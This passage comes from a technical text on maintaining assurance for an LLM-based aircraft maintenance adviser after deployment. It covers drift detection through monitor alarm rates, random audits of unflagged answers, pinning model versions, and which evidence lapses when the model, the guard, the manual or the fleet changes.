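A safety case describes a system as it is on the day someone signs the case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) therefore includes a separate claim that a component will keep meeting its requirements for a stated period. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise call for continuing, incremental assurance as the system changes.

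Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in how people use the system. For example, the adviser might get different questions once the aircraft are old enough for corrosion to be common. The monitor's alarm rate can give a first warning. If the monitor flagged 2% of answers during calibration, the airline should expect about 20 alarms in a week with 1,000 answers. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4, so 34 or more alarms would be over three standard deviations above the average and worth investigating.

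A steady alarm rate proves little, because the monitor may not recognise the new errors. The airline also needs people to check a random sample of answers that raised no alarm. If 2% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 50 a week has a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks.

Aviation has long-standing procedures for handling safety problems and design changes once aircraft are in service. Under European rules, airlines and manufacturers must report a safety occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it. The authority can order a correction on every aircraft of the type, and manufacturers normally need its approval before making a major design change. Before applicants discuss how to get an AI system approved, EASA wants them to explain how they will detect falling performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour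 after deployment.

Suppliers of language models work under much looser rules and generally decide for themselves when to release, change or retire a version. Customers can often choose between a fixed, dated version, which stays available until the supplier retires it, and a general name that automatically switches to the newest version. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a wrong torque value at one airline probably would not count.

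### Updates and recalibration

If an airline requests a model by its general name instead of a specific version, the supplier could replace the model, and the airline's test results would no longer describe the one in use. The airline should therefore fix the version and treat every replacement as a design change. It then has until the supplier retires the old version to test the new one. Checking 3,000 answers at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or more than three months for one engineer. If the supplier gives two months' notice, the airline needs at least two engineers. A model with downloadable weights avoids the deadline, but the airline has to run and maintain it.

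Structured answers can reduce the work of checking a new version. The airline can put the same 3,000 questions to the old and new versions and have a program compare the answers. If 2,940 of the new answers match ones that engineers have already approved, the engineers have to check only the other 60. The comparison is fair only if the supplier has not trained the new version on those questions, which it could do if it keeps its customers' logs.

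Different changes affect different parts of the case:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Work before the adviser returns to use |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Model tests, the guard's measured recall, and thresholds on activations or probabilities | Repeat the tests and recalibrate the monitors |
| Someone changes the temperature or numerical precision | Thresholds on probabilities, and model tests | Recalibrate and repeat a sample of the tests |
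| The airline replaces the guard model | Its recall and false alarm rate | Measure both again on the model's own answers |
| The manufacturer revises the manual | Reference values and the index of tasks | Load the revision and test every changed task |
| The airline adds an aircraft variant | The operational design domain and its tests | Extend the hazard analysis and test questions about the variant |
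| An audit finds an error that raised no alarm | The claim that a monitor covers this hazard | Correct the monitor and search past answers for the same error |

After a model update, the checking program needs the least new work and a monitor that reads activations needs the most. The new model's neurons have different typical values, so the boxes or averages computed from the old model no longer apply.

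Recalibration also uses up test data. If SMIRK's developers added the road worker to the monitor's training images, it would probably stop rejecting him. They would then need a different figure to test whether the monitor still rejects people whose clothes don't appear in those images.
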